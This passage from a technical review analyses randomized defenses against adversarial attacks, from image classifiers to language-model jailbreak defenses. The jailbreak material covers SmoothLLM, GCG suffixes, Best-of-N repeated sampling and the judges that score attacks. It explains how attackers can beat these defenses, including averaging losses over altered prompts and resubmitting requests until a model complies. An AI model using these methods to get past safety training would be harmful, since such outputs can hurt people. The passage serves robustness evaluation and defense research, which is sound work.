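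$$\inf_{\mu}\ \max_{Q}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big]\;=\;\max_{Q}\ \inf_{\mu}\ \mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mu,\,(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta,(x,y))\big].$$

If both sides may randomize, it therefore makes no difference who commits first. This result requires the loss ℓ to be bounded and non-negative, and to take the higher value wherever it jumps so that the attacker has a best perturbation. Counting errors meets these conditions for a network with continuous scores if a score of exactly zero counts as an error.

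The argument relies on the usual conditions for a minimax theorem. The expected loss is linear in μ and in *Q*, and any mixture of two permitted strategies is itself permitted. The attacker's set of strategies is compact, which roughly means that a sequence of ever better attacks cannot lead to a limit outside the set. The defender's set may not be compact, so an optimal defense may not exist, but the defender can get as close as desired to the optimal expected loss.

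Randomizing is useful only to the player who commits first, while the other can still respond. Once the defender has committed to μ, the attacker gains nothing by randomizing, because some single perturbation of each image does at least as well as any mixture. Likewise, once the attacker has fixed *Q*, the defender can do as well with deterministic classifiers as with random ones.

The theorem doesn't provide a way to find the equilibrium. *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* approximates it by listing a finite set of published defenses and attacks. If *A*ᵢⱼ is the accuracy of defense *i* under attack *j*, the defender looks for the probabilities *q* that maximize *v* subject to

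$$\sum_i q_i A_{ij}\ge v\quad\text{for every listed attack } j.$$

A linear program solves this in polynomial time. The guarantee *v* holds only against the listed attacks. If the list had included averaged PGD but not ARC, for example, *v* would have overstated the robustness of a BAT ensemble.

### When one deterministic classifier does as well

Meunier and colleagues motivate randomization with a small example. Half of the data points are at 0 and have label −1. The rest are split equally between −1 and +1 and have label +1. The attacker can move a point by up to 1. One classifier answers +1 only below −½, and the other only above ½. If either classifier is used alone, the attacker can cause an error on every point, so the risk is 1. Choosing between the two at random with equal probability lowers the risk to ¾.

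But a classifier that always answers −1 has a risk of ½, because the attacker cannot make it wrong on the points with label −1. No defense, random or deterministic, can do better, since the attacker can move every point to 0, where both labels are equally common. The mixture has a lower risk than either of its two members but a higher risk than this deterministic classifier.

*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, by Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), compares randomized and deterministic classifiers. For each image, define the gap as the average of the members' worst-case errors, with a separate perturbation for each member, minus the mixture's error under the attacker's best single perturbation. The benefit of mixing is the average of this gap over all images, and the mixture's risk equals the members' average risk minus this benefit. The mixture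 therefore beats its best member exactly when the benefit exceeds the difference between the members' average risk and the lowest of their risks. With two members and equal probabilities, this is again the condition *p*₁ > |*R*₁ − *R*₂|.

Allowing every deterministic classifier changes the answer. With two classes, some deterministic classifier always does at least as well as a given random one. Let *h*(*x*) be the probability that the random classifier answers +1, and let *h*_t be the deterministic classifier that answers +1 when *h*(*x*) exceeds a threshold *t*. To attack an image with label −1, the attacker looks for the point within reach where *h* is highest, and that same point is the best choice against *h*_t for every *t*. For label +1, it is the point where *h* is lowest. Averaging over thresholds therefore gives

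$$R(h)=\int_0^1 R(h_t)\,dt.$$

*R*(*h*) is the average of the thresholded classifiers' risks, so at least one *h*_t has a risk no higher than *R*(*h*). In the example by Meunier and colleagues, thresholds below ½ produce a classifier that answers +1 if either member does, with a risk of 1. Thresholds from ½ upwards require both members to answer +1, which never happens, so they produce the constant classifier, with a risk of ½. The mixture's risk is the average of the two, ¾.

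This seems to contradict the theorem, also for two classes, that a mixture can beat any deterministic classifier. The difference comes from the penalty for attacking. Suppose moving an image raises its probability of error from 0 to 0.5 and incurs a penalty of λ = 0.2. Against the random classifier, the attacker gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Against the thresholded versions, the attack succeeds completely for half the thresholds and fails for the others, where the attacker doesn't attempt it. The average gain is 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.4. Randomness helps the defender here because the attacker incurs the penalty even when an attempt fails. Without a penalty, both gains are 0.5 and the advantage disappears.

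The threshold argument also fails with three or more classes. Suppose three images, one from each class, are at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, and the attacker can move each image by up to 1 in any direction. The attacker can move any two images to the midpoint between them, but cannot move all three to the same point. A deterministic classifier must pick one label at each midpoint, so an image is safe only if the classifier picks its label at both midpoints it can reach. Every two images share a midpoint, so at most one image can be safe, and the best robust accuracy for a deterministic classifier is one third.

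Two classifiers can both be correct on the unmoved images but differ at the midpoints, where one favors the corner that comes first going clockwise and the other favors the corner that comes second. Each classifier misclassifies every class at one of that class's midpoints, so both have 0% robust accuracy. An equal mixture has 50%, because exactly one of the two is right at any midpoint. Random choice therefore beats every deterministic classifier here, even when attacks carry no penalty. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so the two-class result does not rule out such a benefit there, although the small gains from mixing independently trained networks are little evidence of one.

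Replacing a mixture with a deterministic classifier can also require more computation. To apply a threshold, the defender has to know *h*(*x*), which means running every member on every input instead of only the sampled ones. With noise added to the input, there are infinitely many possible draws, so the defender can only estimate *h*(*x*). *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a general method for removing the randomness from classifiers of this kind while retaining their performance. The method extends to procedures that certify a radius around each input within which the classifier's answer cannot change.

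## Language model defenses that randomize prompts or answers

A language model usually picks each token of its answer (a word or part of a word) at random, so it may refuse a request once and comply the next time. A defender can add more randomness by altering the prompt before it reaches the model. There are far too many possible alterations to try them all, so an attacker who wants an average over them has to estimate it from a sample. A simpler attack is to repeat the request until the model complies. This can work because attackers usually want a jailbreak, an answer that the developers trained the model not to give, and a single one may be enough.

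### Searching over tokens

PGD depends on making small changes to pixels, but tokens are discrete, so an attacker can only replace one with another. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a standard attack that adds a string of tokens (a suffix) to a harmful request, therefore uses the gradient only to choose candidate replacements. It runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss. The loss is the negative log-probability that the answer begins with a chosen compliant phrase *T*. A default run takes 500 steps with 512 candidates each, or 256,000 evaluations.

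This loss doesn't require averaging over sampled answers, because the model gives the exact probability of any particular phrase. If a defense alters the prompt at random, though, the attacker can score a suffix *S* for the request *G* by its average loss over *m* alterations *A*₁, …, *A*ₘ:

$$\hat L_m(S)=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P\big(T\mid A_i([G;S])\big).$$

This is EOT with a search in place of the gradient step. With *m* = 10, a default run needs 2.56 million evaluations.

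Keeping the candidate with the best of 512 noisy scores also causes selection error, as in attacks on random image classifiers. If all the candidates are equally good and their scores vary independently and normally, the winner's average score overstates its quality by about three standard deviations of that average. With *m* = 10 draws per candidate, this is almost one standard deviation of a single draw. Using the same random seeds for all candidates and rescoring the winner with new draws help here too.

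### How SmoothLLM votes

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, found that GCG's suffixes are brittle. Without a defense, GCG succeeded on 98% of requests to Vicuna and 51% of requests to Llama 2, two open models. For some kinds of alteration, changing 10% of the characters in each suffix brought this below 1%. Their defense exploits the brittleness in four steps:

1. It makes *N* copies of the prompt and randomly alters a fixed percentage of the characters in each, by inserting new ones, replacing scattered ones or overwriting a continuous block.
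2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge, which may be a list of keywords or another model, decides which answers are jailbreaks.
4. If more than half are jailbreaks, the defense returns one of those at random. Otherwise it returns one of the other answers.

With ten copies, the defense fails if at least six produce a jailbreak. If the copies are independent, the binomial formula for majority votes gives:

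| Jailbreak chance per copy | Chance that the vote fails | Average number of tries until it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00000002% | 4.9 billion |
| 10% | 0.015% | 6,800 |
| 20% | 0.64% | 157 |
| 30% | 4.7% | 21 |
| 60% | 63% | 1.6 |

The vote is very effective against a prompt that rarely works after being altered, but not against one that usually does. In reported results, SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both open models. It was less effective against PAIR, in which another language model writes fluent prompts. PAIR's success rate fell from 82% to 47% on Vicuna, from 50% to 25% on GPT-4 and from 76% to 12% on GPT-3.5. *CCJA* (2025), which proposes another attack with fluent prompts, also reports that SmoothLLM counters GCG but is less effective against such prompts.

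A defense can stop GCG's brittle suffixes without randomness. With a deterministic filter that rejects improbable text, GCG's average success rate across four models was 0.5%, compared with 0.75% with SmoothLLM. SmoothLLM did better against PAIR, which had an average success rate of 21% with SmoothLLM and 36% with the filter.

The alterations also lower accuracy on ordinary questions. With 20 copies and 5% of characters overwritten, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 70.3% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and from 33.8% to 25.6% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions. Robey and colleagues propose a variant that answers the original prompt whenever the vote finds no jailbreak. As written, this can't work, because a brittle attack fails on the altered copies, so the vote finds no jailbreak and the defense answers the original prompt with the attack intact. They still report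 success rates of 0–2% for GCG against this variant, so their code probably uses a different rule.

*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses transformations that preserve the prompt's meaning instead of character noise, which hurts normal performance too much. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. An attacker can differentiate through that noise and average the gradients, as with images, but still has to turn the result into real tokens.

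### A guarantee that depends on the suffix

Robey and colleagues also give a formula for the probability that SmoothLLM stops an attack. They assume that the suffix is *k*-unstable, meaning that the attack fails if at least *k* of its characters change and succeeds otherwise. Suppose the prompt has *m* characters, *m*_S of them in the suffix, and the defense replaces *M* characters with random ones from an alphabet of *v*. The probability that one copy defeats the attack is

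$$\alpha=\sum_{i=k}^{\min(M,m_S)}\frac{\binom{m_S}{i}\binom{m-m_S}{M-i}}{\binom mM}\ \sum_{\ell=k}^{i}\binom i\ell\Big(\frac{v-1}{v}\Big)^{\ell}\Big(\frac1v\Big)^{i-\ell}.$$

The fraction is the probability that *i* of the *M* replacements land in the suffix. The inner sum is the probability that at least *k* of these change the character. The published formula has *M* instead of *m*_S in the first binomial coefficient. This must be a mistake, because the probabilities then don't add up to one. SmoothLLM succeeds if the attack fails on at least half of the *N* copies.

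The average attacked prompt for Llama 2 had 168 characters, 96 of them in the suffix. Replacing 5% of the prompt means replacing eight characters. With an alphabet of 100 characters and ten copies, the corrected formula gives:

| Changes needed to break the suffix (*k*) | One copy defeats the attack | SmoothLLM defeats the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.7% | nearly 100% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 8 | 0.9% | nearly 0% |

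The guarantee thus depends almost entirely on *k*, and the attacker chooses the suffix. Adding copies improves protection only if a single copy defeats the attack more often than not, although Robey and colleagues write that protection improves as the number of copies grows. In the last row, extra copies weaken the defense. The guarantee applies only to a suffix whose instability the defender already knows, unlike the certificate for randomized smoothing, which covers every perturbation within a radius.

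The all-or-nothing assumption is also unrealistic, because some attacks survive a given number of changes by chance. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces it with (*k*, ε)-instability, which allows a small probability ε that the attack still works, and estimates the success pattern from data. This makes the formula more believable for known attacks, but it doesn't cover new ones until the defender measures their instability too. The analysis also uses only models with seven billion parameters.

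### Testing SmoothLLM with an averaged attack

Robey and colleagues argue that GCG cannot attack SmoothLLM directly because the defense is not differentiable. But the judge's verdict on an undefended model isn't differentiable either, and GCG gets around that by maximizing the probability of a compliant phrase instead. The team met a more practical problem when they tried to average gradients over altered copies of the prompt. Changing a few characters can change the number of tokens, so the gradients can have different dimensions and can't simply be added.

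The SmoothLLM paper attacked a substitute defense that alters tokens instead of characters, using GCG to minimize the average loss over the altered copies. The resulting suffixes were no stronger against SmoothLLM than ones made for an undefended model. The paper presents this as evidence of robustness, but it could equally mean that the substitute was a poor match for SmoothLLM. Changing one character can break a familiar token into several unusual ones, while the substitute swaps one token for another. Averaging over more token changes would not correct that difference.

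The mismatch in sizes affects only the gradient, so a search could take its suggested replacements from the substitute or the undefended model and still score them on real character alterations using the average loss above. This would be a much better test. GCG took about 90 minutes per suffix on an A100 graphics card, so a run with *m* = 10 would take around 15 hours, which is slow but feasible for a white-box attacker.

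GCG may also be the wrong attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) consider current gradient-based attacks on text unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on the text. They tested twelve defenses using reinforcement learning, evolutionary search, gradients and human attackers, choosing the attack they thought most likely to succeed against each defense. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the original evaluations had mostly reported success rates near zero. On a subset of the tests, evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants together succeeded every time.

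The twelve defenses don't include SmoothLLM or any other defense that relies on random changes to the prompt, so the results don't show that SmoothLLM fails. They are still reason to treat a failed GCG attack as weak evidence that a defense is robust.

### One success in *n* tries

If one answer to a prompt is harmful with probability *q*, then *n* independent answers are all harmless with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The probability of at least one harmful answer is therefore

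$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If a prompt has a *q* = 1% chance of producing a harmful answer on each independent try, an attacker who submits it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. The chance of getting none falls exponentially with the number of tries, as it does when an attacker resubmits an image.

A test set contains many prompts with different values of *q*. The easy ones give way quickly, so the remaining ones are increasingly the hard ones and progress slows. The Beta distribution, a flexible family on the range from 0 to 1 with parameters *a* and *b*, shows how this can produce a power law. Averaging over it gives

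$$\mathbb E\big[(1-q)^n\big]=\frac{\Gamma(a+b)\,\Gamma(b+n)}{\Gamma(b)\,\Gamma(a+b+n)}\approx\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,n^{-a},$$

where Γ extends the factorial to non-integers. With *a* = 0.3, ten times as many tries cut the share of unbroken prompts only in half.

| Tries | Broken, if *q* = 10% for every prompt | Broken, if *q* averages 10% with *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
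| 10 | 65% | 39% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 68% |
| 1,000 | near 100% | 84% |

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) observed such slow growth in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, where they tried many randomly altered versions of each harmful request and counted the request as broken once one version succeeded. They fitted the success rate *A* after *N* tries with −log *A* = *cN*⁻ᵈ, where *c* and *d* are constants, and used a tenth of the samples to forecast results with this curve. For GPT-4o, the success rate seemed to grow somewhat faster than the fitted curve.

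*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) attributes the pattern to the distribution of *q*. If enough prompts have a very small *q*, exponential decay on each prompt produces a power law across the whole set. Its data include 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. One model, Llama 3 8B, did not follow a power law.

More recent papers disagree about how general the law is. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses the Beta distribution to predict success at large *N*. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law. Other researchers had seen growth switch to an exponential at very large *N*, and *Escaping Alignment* suggests that this may come from the limited size of the test set. This is plausible because any finite set has a hardest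 breakable prompt, and once only that prompt is left, the curve follows that prompt's exponential.

*Escaping Alignment* also counts altered prompts and sampled answers separately. The distinction matters because asking again helps only if something changes between tries. A model that always picks the most likely token gives the same answer to the same prompt, so a hundred repetitions amount to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the number of distinct answers by the number of tries. The median ratio in its main tests was between 0.97 and 1.00. A much lower ratio would suggest that the tries should not count as separate attempts.

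### Forecasting rare failures

A test with a few hundred queries can miss a failure that appears among millions of users. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that one answer shows the unwanted behavior. With one answer to each of *n* queries, the total risk is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

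A few queries with a large *p*ᵢ often account for most of this risk. To predict the highest probability among many more queries, they convert each probability to a score ψ = −log(−log *p*) and fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare each one is. On this line, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log *p* for the riskiest query by the same factor. If the highest probability is typically one in a million among 100 queries and one in 100,000 among 1,000, the line predicts about one in 3,000 among 100,000 queries.

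Jones and colleagues tested forecasts of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. Their forecasts of the highest probability came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have missed by far more. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

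The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who optimizes prompts breaks that assumption. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly calculates the chance that at least one of *n* queries has a risk above some threshold. If one query in 10,000 exceeds the threshold, this chance is 63% for 10,000 queries from the same distribution, but the figure does not apply to queries designed to exceed the threshold.

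### Improve the prompt or ask again

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, compare using computation to optimize prompts with using it to sample more answers. They ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench requests, and sampled many answers to the prompts from each step. One GCG step took about 92 times as much computation as sampling one more 256-token answer. Moving computation from optimization to sampling raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total computation, and sometimes matched the original attacks with only a hundredth of the computation.

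The table compares GCG with repeating the original request. The Circuit Breakers defense trains the model against attacks. The Llama 2 model had extra training to recover after starting to comply.

| Model | GCG, one answer | GCG, 50 answers | Plain request, one answer | Plain request, 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 25% | 73% | 7% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32% | 65% | 12% | 71% |
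| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 3% | 12% | 1% | 13% |
| Llama 2 7B, extra training | 6% | 37% | 1% | 9% |

Generating a thousand answers takes about as much computation as 11 steps of GCG, which ran for up to 250 steps. On Llama 3.1, the plain request with a thousand answers still did better than GCG with 50 answers. On the Llama 2 model, optimization clearly helped. The ranking of models also changes with the number of answers. Under GCG, Gemma looks safer than Llama 3.1 with one answer but less safe with 50.

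The plain requests differ widely in *q*. Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 12% of them on the first try. If all were equally hard, ten tries would have produced harmful answers to 72%. The measured figure was 31%, rising to 56% after 100 tries.

Beyer and colleagues found that only GCG, and to a lesser extent PAIR, consistently produced better prompts as the attack went on. Even GCG mainly made refusals less common, without making the other answers more harmful. Some attacks that seem to improve over many steps may therefore succeed more often only because they make more attempts.

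Sampling more answers can't make up for a weak attack, though. Nasr and colleagues used reinforcement learning to break Circuit Breakers on every HarmBench request they tested, while GCG with 50 answers succeeded on only 12% of requests in tests by Beyer and colleagues. The two groups may have used different models and judges, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. All four models in the table have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the percentages may not apply to larger systems.

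These experiments don't include a defense that randomly alters prompts, but their numbers can be used for a rough comparison with SmoothLLM using ten copies. A 250-step GCG attack uses as much computation as generating 23,000 answers. SmoothLLM generates ten answers per try, so the same computation covers 2,300 tries. If a prompt already has a 20% chance of jailbreaking each copy, the majority vote fails after 157 tries on average, so repeating the request takes less computation than improving it. At 1%, the attacker would need billions of tries and has to find a better prompt first. Averaging gradients over ten alterations would make each GCG step take ten times as much computation, so the same total would cover only 25 steps. That would be worthwhile if it raised the chance per copy past the range where the vote's failure rate climbs steeply.

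### When the judge is wrong

Evaluators usually use a program to judge whether each answer is harmful. If the program wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, a safe model has a 63% chance of at least one flagged answer in 100 tries. The same formula applies to real jailbreaks, so a success rate that rises with the number of tries can come from either real jailbreaks or false flags.

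*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the judge checked only for expressions of refusal. The success rate for the same attack was 50% when a language model judged it and 42% in an informal manual review.

The judge can also cause errors inside a defense. When SmoothLLM altered too many characters, models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words. The keyword judge counted these replies as jailbreaks because they contained no standard refusal. This may explain an unexpectedly high failure rate with two copies of the prompt and 10% of the characters replaced. SmoothLLM failed on 13.9% of GCG attacks on Vicuna in that setting, even though both answers must count as jailbreaks for the defense to fail.

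Beyer and colleagues had people check 400 answers that their judge had flagged as harmful. They report that 59% were really harmful when the attack produced a single answer, and 54% when only one of many sampled answers had been flagged. Correcting for the judge's errors lowered GCG's success rate on Llama 3.1 with 50 answers only from 65% to 62%, because most successful attacks had several flagged answers. If each flagged answer has a 54% chance of being harmful, at least one of three is harmful 90% of the time.

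That calculation treats the judge's errors as independent. But a judge that misreads one harmless answer to a request may well misread the others, and then three flagged answers are little better evidence than one. The correction for single answers also seems wrong, because it lowers the reported rates by only about a fifth, which would fit a precision of 79%, not 59%. With 59%, GCG's single-answer rate on Llama 3.1 would be 19%, but the corrected results give 25%.

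*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. The correction matters most for attacks that stop at the first flagged answer. In one comparison, it moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) suggests running the judge several times and counting a success only if every verdict agrees. This filters out wrong flags that vary from call to call. If the judge has a 10% chance of wrongly flagging an answer, all five of five calls will be wrong only once in 100,000 cases. But a judge that recognizes a truly harmful answer 90% of the time will confirm it on all five calls only 59% of the time. Repeated calls also don't correct an answer that the judge misclassifies every time, so evaluators still need people to check a sample of the answers, including some that the judge labeled harmless.

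## How many samples were enough, and how to check

Later tests found that some randomized defenses were weaker than they had first seemed. Few of these had seemed strong mainly because the attacker averaged gradients over too few random draws. The table lists the number of draws per step (*m*) and the number of steps (*k*). Where later researchers rebuilt a defense, both accuracies come from their version.

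| Defense | Earlier test | Stronger test | Accuracy under attack | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing and padding | 21 fixed patterns, *k* = 1 | *m* = 30, *k* = 1,000 | 32.8% → 0% | Fixed draws, one-step attack |
| Detection with added noise | EOT on the usual loss | *m* = 40, *k* = 100 | 71.4% → 0% of attacks caught | Loss |
| Stochastic activation pruning | *m* = 10, short attack | Adapted attack with BPDA | 76.7% → 0.1%, at twice the budget | Gradient bias |
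| Adv-BNN, STL-10 | *m* = 1 | Several draws, *k* = 150 | 37.6% → 30.3% | Sample count |
| BaRT | Learned stand-ins, *k* = 40 | Exact gradients where possible, *k* = 40 | 52.3% → 25.2% | Gradient bias |
| Tuned random transformations | *m* = 10, *k* = 100 | *m* = 10, *k* of 1,000 or more | 85.5% → 6.3% | Loss and optimizer |
| DiffPure | *m* = 20, *k* = 100 | *m* = 20, *k* = 200 | 70.6% → 46.8% | Gradient bias |
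| DiffPure, same attacked images | One draw per image | Ten tries per image | 52.7% → 31.1% | Scoring rule |
| Boosted ensemble, CIFAR-10 | Exact average | One member at a time | 61.1% → 40.7% | Loss |
| *DRIFT*, ε = 4/255 | *m* = 5, *k* = 40 | *m* = 20, *k* = 40 | 57.6% → 38.6% | Sample count |

Sample count is the main cause in only two rows, where it accounts for 7 and 19 points. Better gradients, losses or optimizers changed the result by at least 20 points each time. For the tuned transformations and DiffPure, *m* was the same in both tests. The stronger test of random resizing used a higher *m*, but a later attack with *m* = 1 succeeded just as often.

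This sample of defenses is biased, since most were included because somebody broke them. Too small an *m* is also the easiest mistake for defenders to catch themselves, because they only have to change one number and rerun the attack.

### A sweep that stopped too early

The clearest evidence that *m* can matter comes from *DRIFT*. The defense passes each image through one of four small filters, chosen at random, and then through an ordinary classifier. Its developers trained the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, which makes the average hard to estimate from a few draws. They varied *m* in an attack on ViT-B/16, an ImageNet classifier:

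| ε | *m* = 5 | *m* = 10 | *m* = 20 | Images lost from *m* = 10 to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% | 2 |
| 2/255 | 74.55% | 64.50% | 60.79% | 7 |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% | 11 |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% | 12 |

The last column is an inference. All the differences between accuracies are multiples of 1/189, apart from rounding, so the test set probably had 189 images.

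At 1/255, a change of two images is too small to distinguish from no change. At the larger budgets, the attack had clearly not converged. Accuracy at 8/255 fell by 12.70 points in the first doubling and 6.34 in the second. If each further doubling also halved the drop, accuracy would fall by another 6.3 points in total, to about 12%. That is a rough guess from three accuracy figures, each with a standard error of around three points.

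The developers' main adaptive test used only five draws per step. It left this classifier with 56.74% accuracy at 4/255, or 64.17% when the attack replaced the filters with the identity function in the backward pass. The developers present 64.17% as the result against the strongest kind of attack, although the filters are differentiable and the substitution only weakened the attack. That accuracy is 25.6 points higher than what their own attack left with *m* = 20.

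Sampling was unnecessary here because, with four filters, the attacker can compute the exact average from four gradients, or five if the defense sometimes skips the filter. Five random draws take at least as much computation and miss at least one of the four filters 77% of the time. Twenty draws miss one only 1.3% of the time, but still weight the filters unevenly. Using the exact average would have given the result that the sweep approaches as samples increase, with no more computation than the sweep's first column.

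Even that might not be the strongest attack. For ViT-B/16, perturbations made for one filter left accuracy at 71–77% on the others, which the developers take as evidence that attacks do not transfer. But attacks made for one DVERGE network also transferred poorly to the others, and an ensemble of these networks still did badly against an attack that targeted its members one at a time.

### Why so many tests use 20

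AutoAttack's standard mode starts by running the same images through the model several times. If the outputs differ, it recommends the randomized mode, which uses 20 gradients per step. This catches randomness the user has overlooked, but the software doesn't check whether 20 draws are enough.

The randomized mode also runs only two untargeted versions of PGD, without the standard mode's targeted attacks and black-box Square Attack. The software also warns users when Square Attack breaks images that the gradient attacks missed, but users of the randomized mode never get this warning. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) uses the randomized mode for randomized defenses and the standard mode for deterministic ones. This is sensible, but it exposes the deterministic defenses to more kinds of attack.

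Tests of diffusion purifiers mostly use *m* = 20 and 200 steps of PGD. Pei and colleagues and, in *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) took these settings from Lee and Kim. In *AMRM-Pure*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2026) followed Li and colleagues, who had found no gain from raising *m* to 40. But that result was for DiffPure, and a defense with noisier gradients may need more samples.

NADD is a good candidate because it deliberately adds much more noise than DiffPure. In its developers' ablation tests, the noise reaches a standard deviation of 16, compared with about 0.34 for DiffPure on the same scale. A correction step pulls the result back towards the incoming image, so the gradients are not necessarily fifty times noisier, but there is little reason to assume that the same *m* is enough. A larger *m* would also be feasible, because NADD takes at most 38 denoising steps. EOT-50 on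 NADD would therefore need about as many denoising steps as EOT-20 on DiffPure.

For the other defense, *m* may matter less than the gradient. AMRM-Pure uses a network that reconstructs hidden patches of an image, and it repeatedly adjusts the incoming image to make the reconstruction more accurate:

$$x\leftarrow \mathrm{Clip}\big(x-\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L_{\text{rec}}(x))\big).$$

The derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere. Ordinary backpropagation through this step therefore treats the adjustment as a constant and, apart from the clipping, gives the same gradient as BPDA with the identity function. Dou and colleagues state that they used exact gradients. If their code follows the formula, those gradients contain no information about how the purifier responds to the attack, and averaging more of them would not add any.

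Both groups also compare their defenses with adversarial training under AutoAttack, even though PGD with EOT-20 was the stronger attack on the purifiers. The table gives both results, along with the highest AutoAttack result in each paper for an adversarially trained network of the same design. All figures are for ε = 8/255.

| Purifier and dataset | PGD with EOT-20 | AutoAttack | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
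|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 59.52% | 71.09% | 63.38% |
| Dou and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.13% | 75.83% | 63.35% |
| Dou and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 29.91% | 40.13% | 35.65% |
| Dou and colleagues, SVHN | 55.90% | 66.12% | 61.85% |

The purifier leads in every row under AutoAttack but falls behind when each defense is judged by its lower score, although the second row is too close to call. Dou and colleagues themselves warn that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion models. Nguyen and colleagues also rely on AutoAttack for their claim of a record 44.23% on ImageNet.

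Limited computation sometimes forces *m* below 20. Kayhan and Yan (2026), in *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, defend detectors of faked speech by purifying each recording lightly and checking how far the detector's score moves. The defense purifies the recording more strongly only if the score moves a lot. The adaptive attack used 20 steps with eight draws per step, and every draw had to run this whole process. By their timings for one detector, a draw takes about 20 seconds when a third of the recordings trigger the strong purification. At that rate, attacking one recording takes almost an hour without batching.

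They measure the equal error rate, at which the detector misjudges the same share of genuine and faked recordings. On that detector, it rose from about 4% under an attack that ignored the defense to 25% under the adaptive one. They acknowledge that more steps or draws might weaken the defense further, so the 25% is best read as a lower limit on the error. The test set is also small, which more draws would not fix. On a second detector, their defense's rate was 13.33% and DiffPure's was 14.17%, a difference of one recording in 120.

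### Testing the gradient before choosing *m*

An evaluator should test the backward pass first, because averaging cannot repair it. With the random seed fixed, the defense is an ordinary deterministic function. Its computed gradient *g* should then match the slope measured from two nearby points,

$$\frac{L(x+\eta u)-L(x-\eta u)}{2\eta}\approx\langle g,u\rangle,$$

for a small η and any direction *u* of length 1.

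*DRIFT* made this comparison in ten random directions per image, using the identity function in place of the filters in the backward pass. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, depending on η, and the paper concluded that the gradients were informative. But the median gradient had a length of 1.67, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. The slope in a random direction is typically the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of values, or about 0.004 here. The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slope being checked.

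Taking *u* along *g* gives a much larger slope, which should equal the length of *g*. If *g* is the true gradient plus an error at right angles to it, the measured slope is cos²θ times the expected one, where θ is the angle between *g* and the true gradient. Half the expected slope then means a cosine of about 0.71. This check doesn't detect the error when *g* lacks a component of the true gradient but is otherwise correct, so random directions are still worth testing, with the error reported relative to the slope.

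A small η also rarely crosses a jump, such as a rounding boundary or the threshold that triggers strong purification in the audio defense. It doesn't reliably show how the image changes the probabilities of the draws either. The evaluator can look for these effects by using a larger η and averaging the loss over many seeds.

The next step is to attack the defense with a known, fixed seed, as Carlini and colleagues recommend for randomized defenses in their 2019 guidelines. If accuracy stays high, more draws won't help, because either the gradient, loss or optimizer is at fault or the defense is robust without its randomness. An attack that succeeds with a known seed may still fail without it, since the shared-noise tests on diffusion purifiers found a large difference.

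Once the single-draw gradient is right, the evaluator can measure how noisy the average is. This takes two estimates at the same image, each from its own *m* draws. Their cosine is approximately

$$C_m\approx\frac{m}{m+\kappa},$$

where κ is the total variance of a single-draw gradient divided by the squared length of the mean gradient. As in the BaRT calculation, each estimate has a cosine of about √*C*ₘ with the true mean. Suppose two averages of 20 draws have a cosine of 0.1. Then κ is 180, and each has a cosine of only 0.32 with the mean. Doubling *m* to 40 would raise this to 0.43, and reaching 0.7 would take about 170 draws.

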